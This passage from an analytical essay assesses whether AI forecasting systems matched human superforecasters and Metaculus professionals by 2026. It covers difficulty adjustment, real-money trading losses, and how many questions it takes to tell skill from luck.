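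However, this was a weak test of whether the models knew more than the bookmaker. If the odds imply a 70% chance for Spain and a model correctly estimates 55%, both favour Spain, and the model gets no credit for its better estimate. Wang and colleagues also criticise the models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred. But a draw is rarely the most likely of the three results, so a forecaster with perfect probabilities would also predict few draws if it had to pick one result per match. Asking for probabilities would have made the comparison with the odds much more informative.

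The handicap questions avoid some of this problem, because the handicap is meant to give each side about an even chance. The models averaged 54.5% on these, against 53.8% for backing the favourite. Claude scored highest, at 58.7%. That is five more correct answers than backing the favourite would have given, a difference that could easily be luck.

LiveMacroEval compares models with professional economists. Its main score takes the difference between a model's last estimate and the Bloomberg consensus, multiplies it by the effect that such surprises have historically had on US share prices, and compares the result with how prices actually moved around the release. A model that submits the consensus scores zero, and one that predicts the price movements perfectly scores 1. The score therefore measures a model's advantage over the consensus, and it gives more weight to figures that matter to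 investors.

On releases from December 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively tying the consensus of professional economists. The other three models scored below zero. GPT-5 had a timing advantage over the economists because its last estimate came just before each release, while they submitted theirs during the final week.

A later test, in July and August 2026, suggests why beating the consensus is difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone scored −0.080. Its forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.97, while the actual results differed from it by an average of 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents using the same model differed from the consensus by only 0.26, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored +0.020. Staying close to the consensus would by itself have brought the score nearer to zero, so only a small part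 of the improvement is evidence of independent knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated a one-dollar bet every hour at Polymarket prices. On economic growth, all four models made a profit, and three beat the Atlanta branch of the Federal Reserve. On inflation, the Bloomberg consensus and the Cleveland branch beat every model. These results cover only two months of releases. GPT-5's 1,423 bets on growth in the March window all depended on a single published number, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,423 bets on different events.

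### Trading with real money

Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers ultimately test a forecasting system by having it trade on prediction markets for profit. Copying the market price earns nothing in such a test, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to buy. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind from 12 January to 9 March 2026. They gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, with web search and a decision every 15 to 45 minutes.

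All six models lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Opus 4.5, which had beaten young markets in the *TimeSeek* backtest, lost 25.9%. Newer models may do better, but these results are no evidence that the models of early 2026 had an edge large enough to trade on.

The losses don't measure how bad the forecasts were, because trading has costs. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often two to five cents on a contract that pays a dollar. A model that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4%, even if its forecast is as good as the market's. Ten such trades in a row, each using the whole account, would lose about a third of the money. Claude made 886 trades in eight weeks, so these costs may explain a good part of its loss.

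Results also depended heavily on when the test stopped. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February and finished 20.0% behind a month later. If the researchers had published in early February, they could have reported that a model had beaten the market with real money.

The same six models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March. They could trade any market on the site, whereas on Kalshi the researchers had limited them to 29 series of markets. The models may have chosen well, or Polymarket's prices may have been easier to trade against. But one of the six made no trades, which counts as a return of zero, and another made only 18. Return on the account therefore partly measures how much a model chose to bet, so a cautious model with no insight can finish ahead of a better forecaster that trades often.

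## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A live evaluation can use each question only once, so a model released in September answers different questions from one released in March, and neither answers the questions that ForecastBench gave the superforecasters in 2024. If the September questions are easier, the newer model will get a better score without being a better forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute corrects the scores by estimating how hard each question was. Metaculus avoids much of the problem by having humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

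### How the difficulty adjustment works

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores, which was fair only while everyone answered the same questions. In October 2025 the institute switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain the change in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The method treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's effect, a question's effect and chance. If *b*ᵢⱼ is the Brier score of forecaster *i* on question *j*, then

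*b*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is lower for better forecasters, *g*ⱼ is higher for harder questions, and *e*ᵢⱼ is chance. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. Subtracting *g*ⱼ from the score leaves the forecaster's effect plus chance, and averaging over many questions reduces the chance part.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, *g*ⱼ is the Brier score of the due-date market price. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.15 in March, on questions where the market price averaged 0.17, and forecaster B averages 0.10 in September, on questions where the price averaged 0.08. B has the better raw score, but its questions were easier. Subtracting the market's score gives A −0.02 and B +0.02, so A ranks higher because it beat the market and B did not. Adding back the market's overall average of 0.0769 and converting to the Brier Index gives A about 76 and B about 69.

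Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did on them. Comparing two rounds requires forecasters who took part in both. Suppose the superforecasters average 0.10 in 2024 and an older model averages 0.14 on the same questions. The following year, the older model averages 0.19 on new questions and a newer model averages 0.14. The older model's score worsened by 0.05, so the institute would estimate that the new questions are 0.05 harder. The newer model's 0.14 would then correspond to 0.09 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters.

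This conclusion holds only if the older model was equally good both times. A model without web search knows less about current events each month, so its forecasts probably get worse. If that accounts for 0.02 of the decline, the new questions are only 0.03 harder, the newer model's score corresponds to 0.11, and the superforecasters are ahead. Presumably for this reason, ForecastBench leaves models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, as Dominus reports.

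That rule reduces one error but lengthens the chain of comparisons, since no single model can then link 2024 to 2026. Each link adds some error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, and that the comparison between them is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

### How well the adjustment works

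The institute checked its method with a simulation, in which the correct ranking of the forecasters is known. Dominus gives the results as rank correlations, where 1 means a method put the forecasters in the correct order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one. The difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score, 0.78 for a score based on improvement over a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

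Some adjustment is clearly necessary, and the institute's seems good. However, the 0.91 figure describes the ordering of the whole field. A method can separate strong forecasters from weak ones very well and still misrank two nearly equal ones, and the argument about human parity concerns forecasters who are nearly equal.

The method also assumes that a hard question worsens everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives the average forecaster about 0.033 of undeserved credit.

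This could matter a lot, because the superforecasters' advantage over the market is only 0.0173. But the effect was much weaker among the 90 entries that beat the market or came close to it. Based on those entries, Dominus estimated that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would raise their advantage only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. That correction accounts only for how close each price was to 50%, so it could miss other ways the 2024 questions were unusual.

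### Drift in the published index

Even with a good adjustment, readers can't safely compare Brier Index figures from different dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although they had made no new forecasts in between and their adjusted score was almost unchanged.

The change came from the constant that ForecastBench adds back after the subtraction. In 2024 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their resolved market questions and the market had 0.1003, which gives the adjusted score of −0.0173. In April the market's average score over all resolved questions was about 0.056, so the superforecasters' index was

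100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

By August, as more questions resolved, the market's average had risen to 0.0769, and the same calculation gave

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

Gaps between forecasters also change. The superforecasters' lead over someone who submitted the due-date market price shrank from 3.99 index points to 3.34, although their lead in Brier score stayed at 0.0173.

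In August, an AI system from the forecasting company Cassi AI scored 76.6, one point above the superforecasters on the same day. Comparing that score with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly suggest that humans were still well ahead. The drift did not put the system ahead, because the constant is the same for everyone and can't change their order. The system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June, 50 days after the date in its name and so about when it became eligible for the main leaderboard.

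The choice of scale also affects predictions of when AI would catch up with superforecasters. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through the best models' scores over time. The line reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027 using Brier scores and in May 2027 using the Brier Index. The dates differ because progress that looks straight on one scale is curved on the other. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, earlier than both estimates but within the range of uncertainty it had given for each.

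### The July 2026 parity result

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a p-value for each leading AI system to decide whether it had reached parity with superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually reject equality when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

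None of these is close to 0.05, so the test gives no good reason to say that the systems differ from the superforecasters. But it doesn't show that they are equal, since a test with too few questions would also miss a real difference. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a table that the institute posted with the announcement. The superforecasters' median forecast is in the top row, and the AI systems apparently came very close to it on the overall score without passing it.

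Cassi's system did pass the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers significant because those questions more often need judgment about one-off events. The lead in August was only 0.0047, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 for Cassi against −0.0173 for the superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that an earlier version of the system gained almost 0.01 from having a language model review any forecast that differed greatly from the market price. This makes Cassi's lead weaker evidence of independent judgment, though the advantage wasn't unfair, since the superforecasters could see the price too.

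The institute cautions that its statistical extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Such changes have happened before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment pointed out that by mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters.

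### The age of the human forecasts

Eight days after the institute's announcement, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in July 2024, while AI developers have been improving their systems since.

Good Judgment also objects to how the 39 superforecasters worked, which was mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. It normally has superforecasters discuss questions in teams, and it cites experimental evidence that teams do better than individuals. It understands that about eight people forecast each ForecastBench question on average, whereas even its smallest commercial projects typically use at least 16.

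These objections seem largely right about what the result can show. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of a few superforecasters working under time pressure. That is a useful human reference point, but a well-organised human team could do better.

The effect of the forecasts' age is harder to assess. If the difficulty adjustment were perfect, a forecast from 2024 would be as good for comparison as one from last week, but errors could go in either direction. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating the price by a given amount is harder now, and the adjustment overstates the humans' relative skill. On dataset questions, the AI systems may have an advantage because their developers have had two years to study the published templates, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time. Good Judgment compares this to an open-book exam.

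Timing may also have hurt the superforecasters' scores. Those who answered early in the ten-day survey period had older news than the due-date price reflects, and ForecastBench uses that price to measure difficulty. The ten-day-old freeze value scores 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, a larger gap than Cassi's lead of 0.0047. Timing would matter little if most of the superforecasters answered near the deadline.

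Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system did about as well as the market on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they were at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But compared with a market price of 92%, a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. The record is also short, because the central bank normally decides on rates eight times a year.

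A new round of superforecaster predictions would answer part of the objection. If people and AI systems forecast the same questions on the same day, the institute can compare them without adjusting for difficulty. The round planned for fall 2026 had apparently produced no published results by early December. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing competition in which forecasters update their answers and decision-makers propose the topics.

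### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus already runs tournaments that are closer to this. In July, Good Judgment cited them as evidence that humans still led "by a large margin". That matched most results available then, but within six weeks Metaculus published results from a season in which the margin had almost disappeared.

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score for each season in which Metaculus made the comparison. A negative score means the professionals did better. Because the score is based on the logarithm of a ratio, it also shows roughly how much less probability the bots gave to what happened.

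| Season | Bot team's score | Less probability on the actual outcome | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

Each row is a fair comparison, but comparisons between rows are not, because the questions differ. The bots seem to have fallen further behind in early 2025, although their developers were using better models. Metaculus suggests that new types of question may explain this. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. In 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions, and the bots were bad at both. In the second quarter of 2025 they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones.

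The professionals may also have improved. Some told Metaculus that they had learned to work as a team and borrowed one another's methods. A head-to-head score measures only the gap between bots and humans, so it can't show whether the bots got worse or the humans improved.

To investigate, Metaculus looked at one of its own bots, which had used GPT-4o throughout. It came 4th among the bots in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th, 44th and 82nd in the next three seasons. If that bot stayed about equally good, the others must have improved. ForecastBench uses the same reasoning when it links rounds through older models, and both comparisons are weaker if the reference model or bot changes. In this case, OpenAI had made small changes to GPT-4o, and Metaculus had changed the bot's prompt and news source. The number of entrants also grew, which affects ranks, and Metaculus calls the evidence weak.

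The narrowing between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was much larger than any change in the earlier seasons, and it occurred on all three types of question. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions, where they were ahead. The professionals had three days per question that season, up from two in mid-2025, so a shorter time limit can't explain the narrowing. Wilson notes that the further change from spring to summer was too small to mean anything.

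The average can be close to zero even when the two teams' forecasts differ substantially. Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. A few confident misses by the professionals could offset many small wins. The professionals won comfortably if the only measure is which team was closer more often.

The result also depends on which bots are in the team. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals, worse than the team of ten. In summer the top ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The near-tie therefore applies to the strongest entrants combined, and a typical bot is still much worse than the professionals.

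### Rankings of individuals

The humans look better when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten professionals finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine did. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The humans' lead shrinks over time, as it does in the team scores, but it lasts longer.

The bots match the professionals as a team before they do so individually. One likely reason is that the professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each professional's forecast already includes some of the group's knowledge, while each bot works alone until Metaculus takes the median. Individual rankings therefore partly compare people who share information with bots that don't.

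Missing answers also affect Metaculus rankings, which are based on total score. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, which would have put it among the better professionals. It answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, so the ranking may make some bots look worse than their forecasts were.

The Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to the public, produces more striking headlines. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) recounts that a bot from the forecasting company Mantic came eighth out of 549 in summer 2025, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. In spring 2026 a bot from another company, Preseen, came third. On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still in progress, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

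These placings are weaker evidence about elite human forecasters than they seem. Wilson, who runs the comparisons at Metaculus, cautioned in 2025 that the Cup had only 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest in its success, likewise describes such placings as more like results from exhibitions than from strict head-to-head competitions.

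The choice of human opponents can completely change how good a bot looks. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of Metaculus's house bots in three Cups, both against all human entrants and against only those who had forecast more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Place among all | Place among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
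| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the house bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who answered regularly. Most of the people it beat had skipped many questions, whereas a program can easily answer every one. The specialised bots that reached the top ten did much better, since they also beat nearly all of the regular forecasters.

### Where ForecastBench and Metaculus agree

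In both evaluations, the best AI systems were clearly behind top human forecasters in 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. In October 2025, the superforecasters' overall Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. Metaculus's professionals had won easily a few months earlier. By summer 2026, neither evaluation showed a statistically clear difference between the best humans and the best AI systems.

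This agreement is better evidence than either result alone because the two designs have different weaknesses. ForecastBench uses old human forecasts and has to correct for forecasters having answered different questions, but it has many more questions. Metaculus has only about 100 shared questions a season, but its human forecasters are current, experienced and able to work together. The old baseline can't explain the near-tie at Metaculus, so Good Judgment's main objection is fair but probably doesn't fully explain ForecastBench's parity result.

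Neither set of results supports a claim that AI has moved ahead. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. Both sets of results fit "equal". Some placings in the Cup and Cassi's narrow lead on market questions also fit "beat", but the professionals were still very slightly ahead at Metaculus.

Cassi entered both evaluations, which allows a rough comparison. In Metaculus's spring tournament its bot finished 14th in the individual ranking, below all ten professionals. The Cassi system that passed the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions dates from less than a month after that tournament ended. Cassi may have improved its system in between, and the professionals could confer. But the difference suggests that "human level" is easier to reach on ForecastBench, where the humans mostly worked alone in 2024, than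 at Metaculus.

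## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

ForecastBench and Metaculus have used far too few questions so far to settle whether the best AI systems or the best human forecasters are better, mainly because real events are a noisy way to grade probabilities.

### Why a perfect forecaster can score badly

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has a 10% chance of happening, and says so. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the Brier score is 0.01. The other time it does happen, and the score is 0.81, although nobody could have made a better forecast. Someone who had wrongly said 40% would have scored 0.36 in that case and looked much more skilful.

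MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the size of this luck with the size of the skill that a tournament is meant to measure. A forecast that is 10 percentage points away from the true chance worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. The luck on a single question has a standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average, of

|2*f* − 1| × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

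where *p* is the true chance and *f* is the forecast. For an event with a 50% chance and a forecast of 60%, this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, ten times the cost of the error. Averaging over *N* questions divides the luck by √*N*, so the two are equal after 100 questions. Even then, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. After 400 questions, the chance is still about 2%.

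In practice both forecasters are imperfect. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The better forecaster, typically off by 10 percentage points, beat the worse one, typically off by 15, in only 78% of the simulations.

A better forecaster can win a contest without the result proving that it is better. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed against one with fairly large random errors. Even with 100 unrelated questions, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

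### How many questions a small gap needs

In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals on 99 shared questions. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the results, ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

That interval, which extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, also shows how much the score varied from question to question. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82, and multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The average gap was therefore tiny compared with the variation.

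The usual formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true gap *d*, when the standard deviation is *s*, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to significance at the 5% level in either direction, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With *s* = 18.15 and *d* = 1.25, the comparison needs about 1,650 questions. Collecting that many would take more than five years at 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, and by then developers would have replaced every bot in the comparison.

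| True gap per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1.25 points | about 1,650 |
| 2.5 points | about 410 |
| 5 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 26 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The spring season was therefore large enough to detect a gap of about five points reliably, but it had only about a one in ten chance of detecting a gap of 1.25. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the research project that identified the first superforecasters, gives a much lower estimate of around 100 separate questions, which took that project nine months. That may be enough to separate consistently good forecasters from lucky guessers, because the gap between them is wider, but it isn't enough to rank the best forecasters.

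The figure of 1,650 depends on several assumptions. It treats the observed gap as the true one, although the interval allows anything from a clear lead for the professionals to a small lead for the bots. It also assumes that the standard deviation stays at 18. Metaculus's reported interval for 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 implies a standard deviation of about 42, and at that level a gap of 1.25 would need about 8,800 questions. The variation probably fell because the two teams' forecasts became more alike. A one-sided test of whether the professionals were better, like the one Metaculus used, would need about 1,300 questions. Finally, the calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated, which is often untrue, and that average scores follow a bell curve. The bell curve is reasonable for 1,650 questions, but small samples are less reliable because, as Metaculus found in 2024,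 its own bots occasionally made disastrous forecasts.

Supporting a claim that the two sides are equal also takes a large sample. Metaculus would need roughly 1,265 questions to show that the true gap is within about one point of the estimate.

ForecastBench has more questions overall, but the superforecasters' score on market questions rests on only 57. Dominus gives their 0.0173 advantage over the market price an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. With so few questions, a single outcome can matter a lot. Suppose the market gave an event a 50% chance and the superforecasters gave it 80%. They would gain 0.21 on the market if it happened and lose 0.39 if it didn't. That difference of 0.60, spread over 57 questions, changes their average advantage by 0.0105, which is more than half of the 0.0173.

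The interval for Cassi AI's advantage runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the system's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters has a margin of error of about 0.024 either way, five times the lead. That margin will shrink slowly if it depends on the 2024 questions, because only one more of them resolved in July 2026.

### When one event decides many questions

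In 2024, Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before the end of the year. If the strain spread, many of the answers would be "yes", and if it stayed contained, most would be "no". Paleka and colleagues note that in September 2024, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A single war can likewise decide questions about oil prices, refugees and the number of battles.

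Related outcomes matter in a comparison when the forecasters disagree about the common cause. If one team expects the mpox strain to spread and the other does not, a single outbreak gives the first team an advantage on all 15 questions. The outbreak doesn't change the gap between their scores if both teams gave the same forecasts.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the scores within a group, the effective number is

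*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If 300 questions fall into 20 groups of 15, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective number of questions is 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.3), or about 58. With a correlation of 0 it would be 300, and with a correlation of 1 it would be 20, one for each group.

Adding questions to a group soon stops helping much. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which applies the same formula to repeated answers from one language model, gives 1/*ρ* as the limit on how many unrelated questions a group can be worth. With a correlation of 0.3, that limit is 3.3, and 15 mpox questions would already be worth 2.9, so asking about another 100 countries would add little.

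Correlation between questions also raises the number needed for Metaculus. If its questions came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, detecting a gap of 1.25 would take about 2,970 questions instead of 1,650.

Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but researchers can estimate it from the scores if they know which questions belong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow when scores within a group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large. The test's 9,622 questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones would have. Questions about real events are harder to group than questions about a passage, because a war or a financial crisis can link questions that seemed unrelated.

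Metaculus proposed a simpler correction in 2024, which was to give related questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* logically related ones gets a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

Under Metaculus's weights, three related questions count as 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, as the effective sample size formula gives for a correlation of 0.5. A set of 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship counts as about six. When Metaculus applied the weights to a leaderboard part-way through a season, one bot rose from 13th to 6th. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus admits that some of the weights are a matter of judgment, so organisers should fix them before the outcomes are known, so that they can't choose weights that favour a particular result.

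### Why templated questions add less than their number suggests

A program can produce thousands of questions from a template, but many of them depend on the same events. In an extreme case, Karger and colleagues originally built half of each 1,000-question ForecastBench set by pairing questions from the other half, and asked for the probability of every combination of outcomes. One pair of dataset questions could require 32 forecasts. These questions tested a useful skill, understanding how two events are related, but they added no new events. They still counted towards the 6,389 results the paper used to rank the models.

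Asking the same question about several dates has a similar effect. If a company's share price is far above its starting level after 90 days, it is probably still above that level after 180. Of the 200 questions the superforecasters answered in 2024, 90 came from markets, which leaves about 110 from datasets. Their 521 resolved dataset results must therefore be mostly repeats of the same questions at different dates. If the correlation between dates were 0.5, the 521 results would give about as much information as 180 unrelated questions.

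The outcomes of different questions from one template can also share a cause. A cold spell can lower the temperature at most French weather stations at once, and a stock market crash can make hundreds of share-price questions resolve to "no". With both effects present, the effective number of questions would be even lower.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests treat every question as independent and may therefore overstate how certain the results are. They are somewhat reassured by the variety of subjects and sources. That variety helps with a shock that affects only one source, such as a cold winter in France, but not with the overlap between several dates for the same question.

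Results from ordinary benchmarks also suggest that adding similar tasks has limits. In *Position*, Oh (2026) examined ten public leaderboards and checked whether the model with the better average was also better by a meaningful amount, on most tasks, and after a few tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, it failed at least one of these tests. On one leaderboard with 57 subjects, using anywhere from 7 to all 57 made little difference. This is partly because Oh's method divides the gap by the variation between tasks, which doesn't shrink as tasks are added. By the same measure, the spring gap at Metaculus was 1.25 / 18.15 = 0.07, well below the 0.2 that Oh treats as the smallest meaningful effect.

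### Picking winners from a large field

Testing many forecasters at once creates a different problem, because some can look skilled by luck alone. Metaculus illustrates this with 100 fair coins, each tossed five times. About three will land heads every time, and anyone who looked only at those three would think they were biased.

Dominus's comparison with the market price covered 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much the average score depended on which questions were included, then applied a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the reported findings. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none was significantly better.

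Before the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, seemed to beat the price. But 90 of the 527 entries were close enough to the price that their true advantage could have been zero. If it was zero for all 90, chance alone would have put 2.5% of them, or about two, significantly above the price.

Dominus argues that these two results deserve attention without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human standard in 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute named its system for being at the top of the leaderboard, and it got there largely through the same outcomes that Dominus then tested. Among 90 unrelated entries with no real advantage, at least one would match Cassi's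 p-value of 0.004 or do better about 30% of the time.

The absence of significant winners doesn't show that nobody can beat the market. To pass the correction alone, an entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001. A forecaster with a true advantage of 0.0173, tested on a sample like the superforecasters' 57 questions, would pass only about 4% of the time. The 442 losing entries are much stronger evidence, because so many significant results in one direction can't be luck.

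Luck can also decide who finishes first. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. They gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The many less accurate contestants had more varied scores, and a few of them were lucky enough to finish ahead. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. It is probably also weaker among AI systems, because Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were unrelated, whereas many bots use the same models and read the same news.

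A leaderboard that updates every night adds another set of comparisons. If two forecasters are equally good, the lead may change several times as questions resolve, and someone who checks daily can report the first change as a breakthrough. Statisticians can calculate confidence intervals that remain valid however often people check, but these are wider than ordinary ones.

### What the remedies cost

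The easiest way to reduce the number of questions needed is to compare forecasters on the same questions and analyse the difference in their scores on each one. In the original ForecastBench results, the confidence interval for the superforecasters' score ran from 0.076 to 0.116 and the best model's from 0.099 to 0.146. These intervals overlap, but the paired test gave a p-value below 0.001. Karger and colleagues explain that a hard question tends to worsen everyone's score, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. If two forecasters' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, a paired comparison needs a tenth as many questions as an unpaired one.

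MacKay gives a rule of thumb for paired Brier scores. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, a gap of more than 0.02 between their scores is good evidence that one is better. MacKay won a 64-match World Cup forecasting contest in 2010 by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

Pairing requires everyone to answer the same questions at about the same time, and good human forecasters are expensive. For the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues guaranteed each of 39 superforecasters $1,000, with bonuses on top. That is at least $195 per question for the 200 questions, and 1,650 questions at the same rate would cost more than $320,000. Pairing also would not lower the 1,650 figure, because Metaculus's head-to-head score is already a paired comparison.

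Shorter questions provide results sooner. At its current pace, MiniBench could produce 1,650 questions in about a year, and Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 54% of the bot developers surveyed found it useful for improving their systems. But professionals don't answer MiniBench's questions, and skill at forecasting the next two weeks may not carry over to the next two years. Miller shows that running a model several times on each question reduces only the randomness in the model's own responses. Reducing the luck that comes from the events themselves requires asking about more events, because an election has the same outcome however many times the model forecasts it.

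Organisers can also pool seasons. Weighting Metaculus's first four comparisons by their precision gives an average of about −15, with an interval from roughly −20 to −10, which is a much clearer win for the professionals than in any single season. The differences between those four seasons were also small enough to be due to chance, so the bots' apparent decline in 2025 may not have been real. But pooling hides change. Including spring 2026 too would move the average to about −6, which doesn't describe either the early bots or the recent ones.

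Waiting periods, such as ForecastBench's 50 days, delay scores but make them more stable. Waiting can also remove a bias. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions on whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two have resolved, both "yes", because a question can resolve "no" only at the end. A forecaster who always said 50% then has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly said 20% has a worse score of 0.64. After ten years, the first forecaster still has 0.25, and the second has a better score of 0.16. In its 2024 analysis, Metaculus therefore left out questions that had resolved early until their scheduled end dates.

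Publishing intervals alongside scores takes almost no effort and can change how a ranking looks. In spring 2026, the top bot averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, with an interval from 15.2 to 22.6, while the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9, with an interval from 9.2 to 18.6. These intervals are probably too narrow if they were calculated as if related questions were independent.

To limit the problem of many comparisons, Metaculus decided in advance on one main comparison, between a team of top bots and the professionals. This protects the main result but leaves uncertain the ranking of individual bots, which determines the prize money.

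## Winning the ranking without forecasting better

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters are trying to get the best expected score. But prize money and publicity go mostly to whoever finishes first. Entrants who only want to win lose nothing by finishing last instead of second, and an honest forecast can lower their chance of finishing first.

### Betting everything on one election

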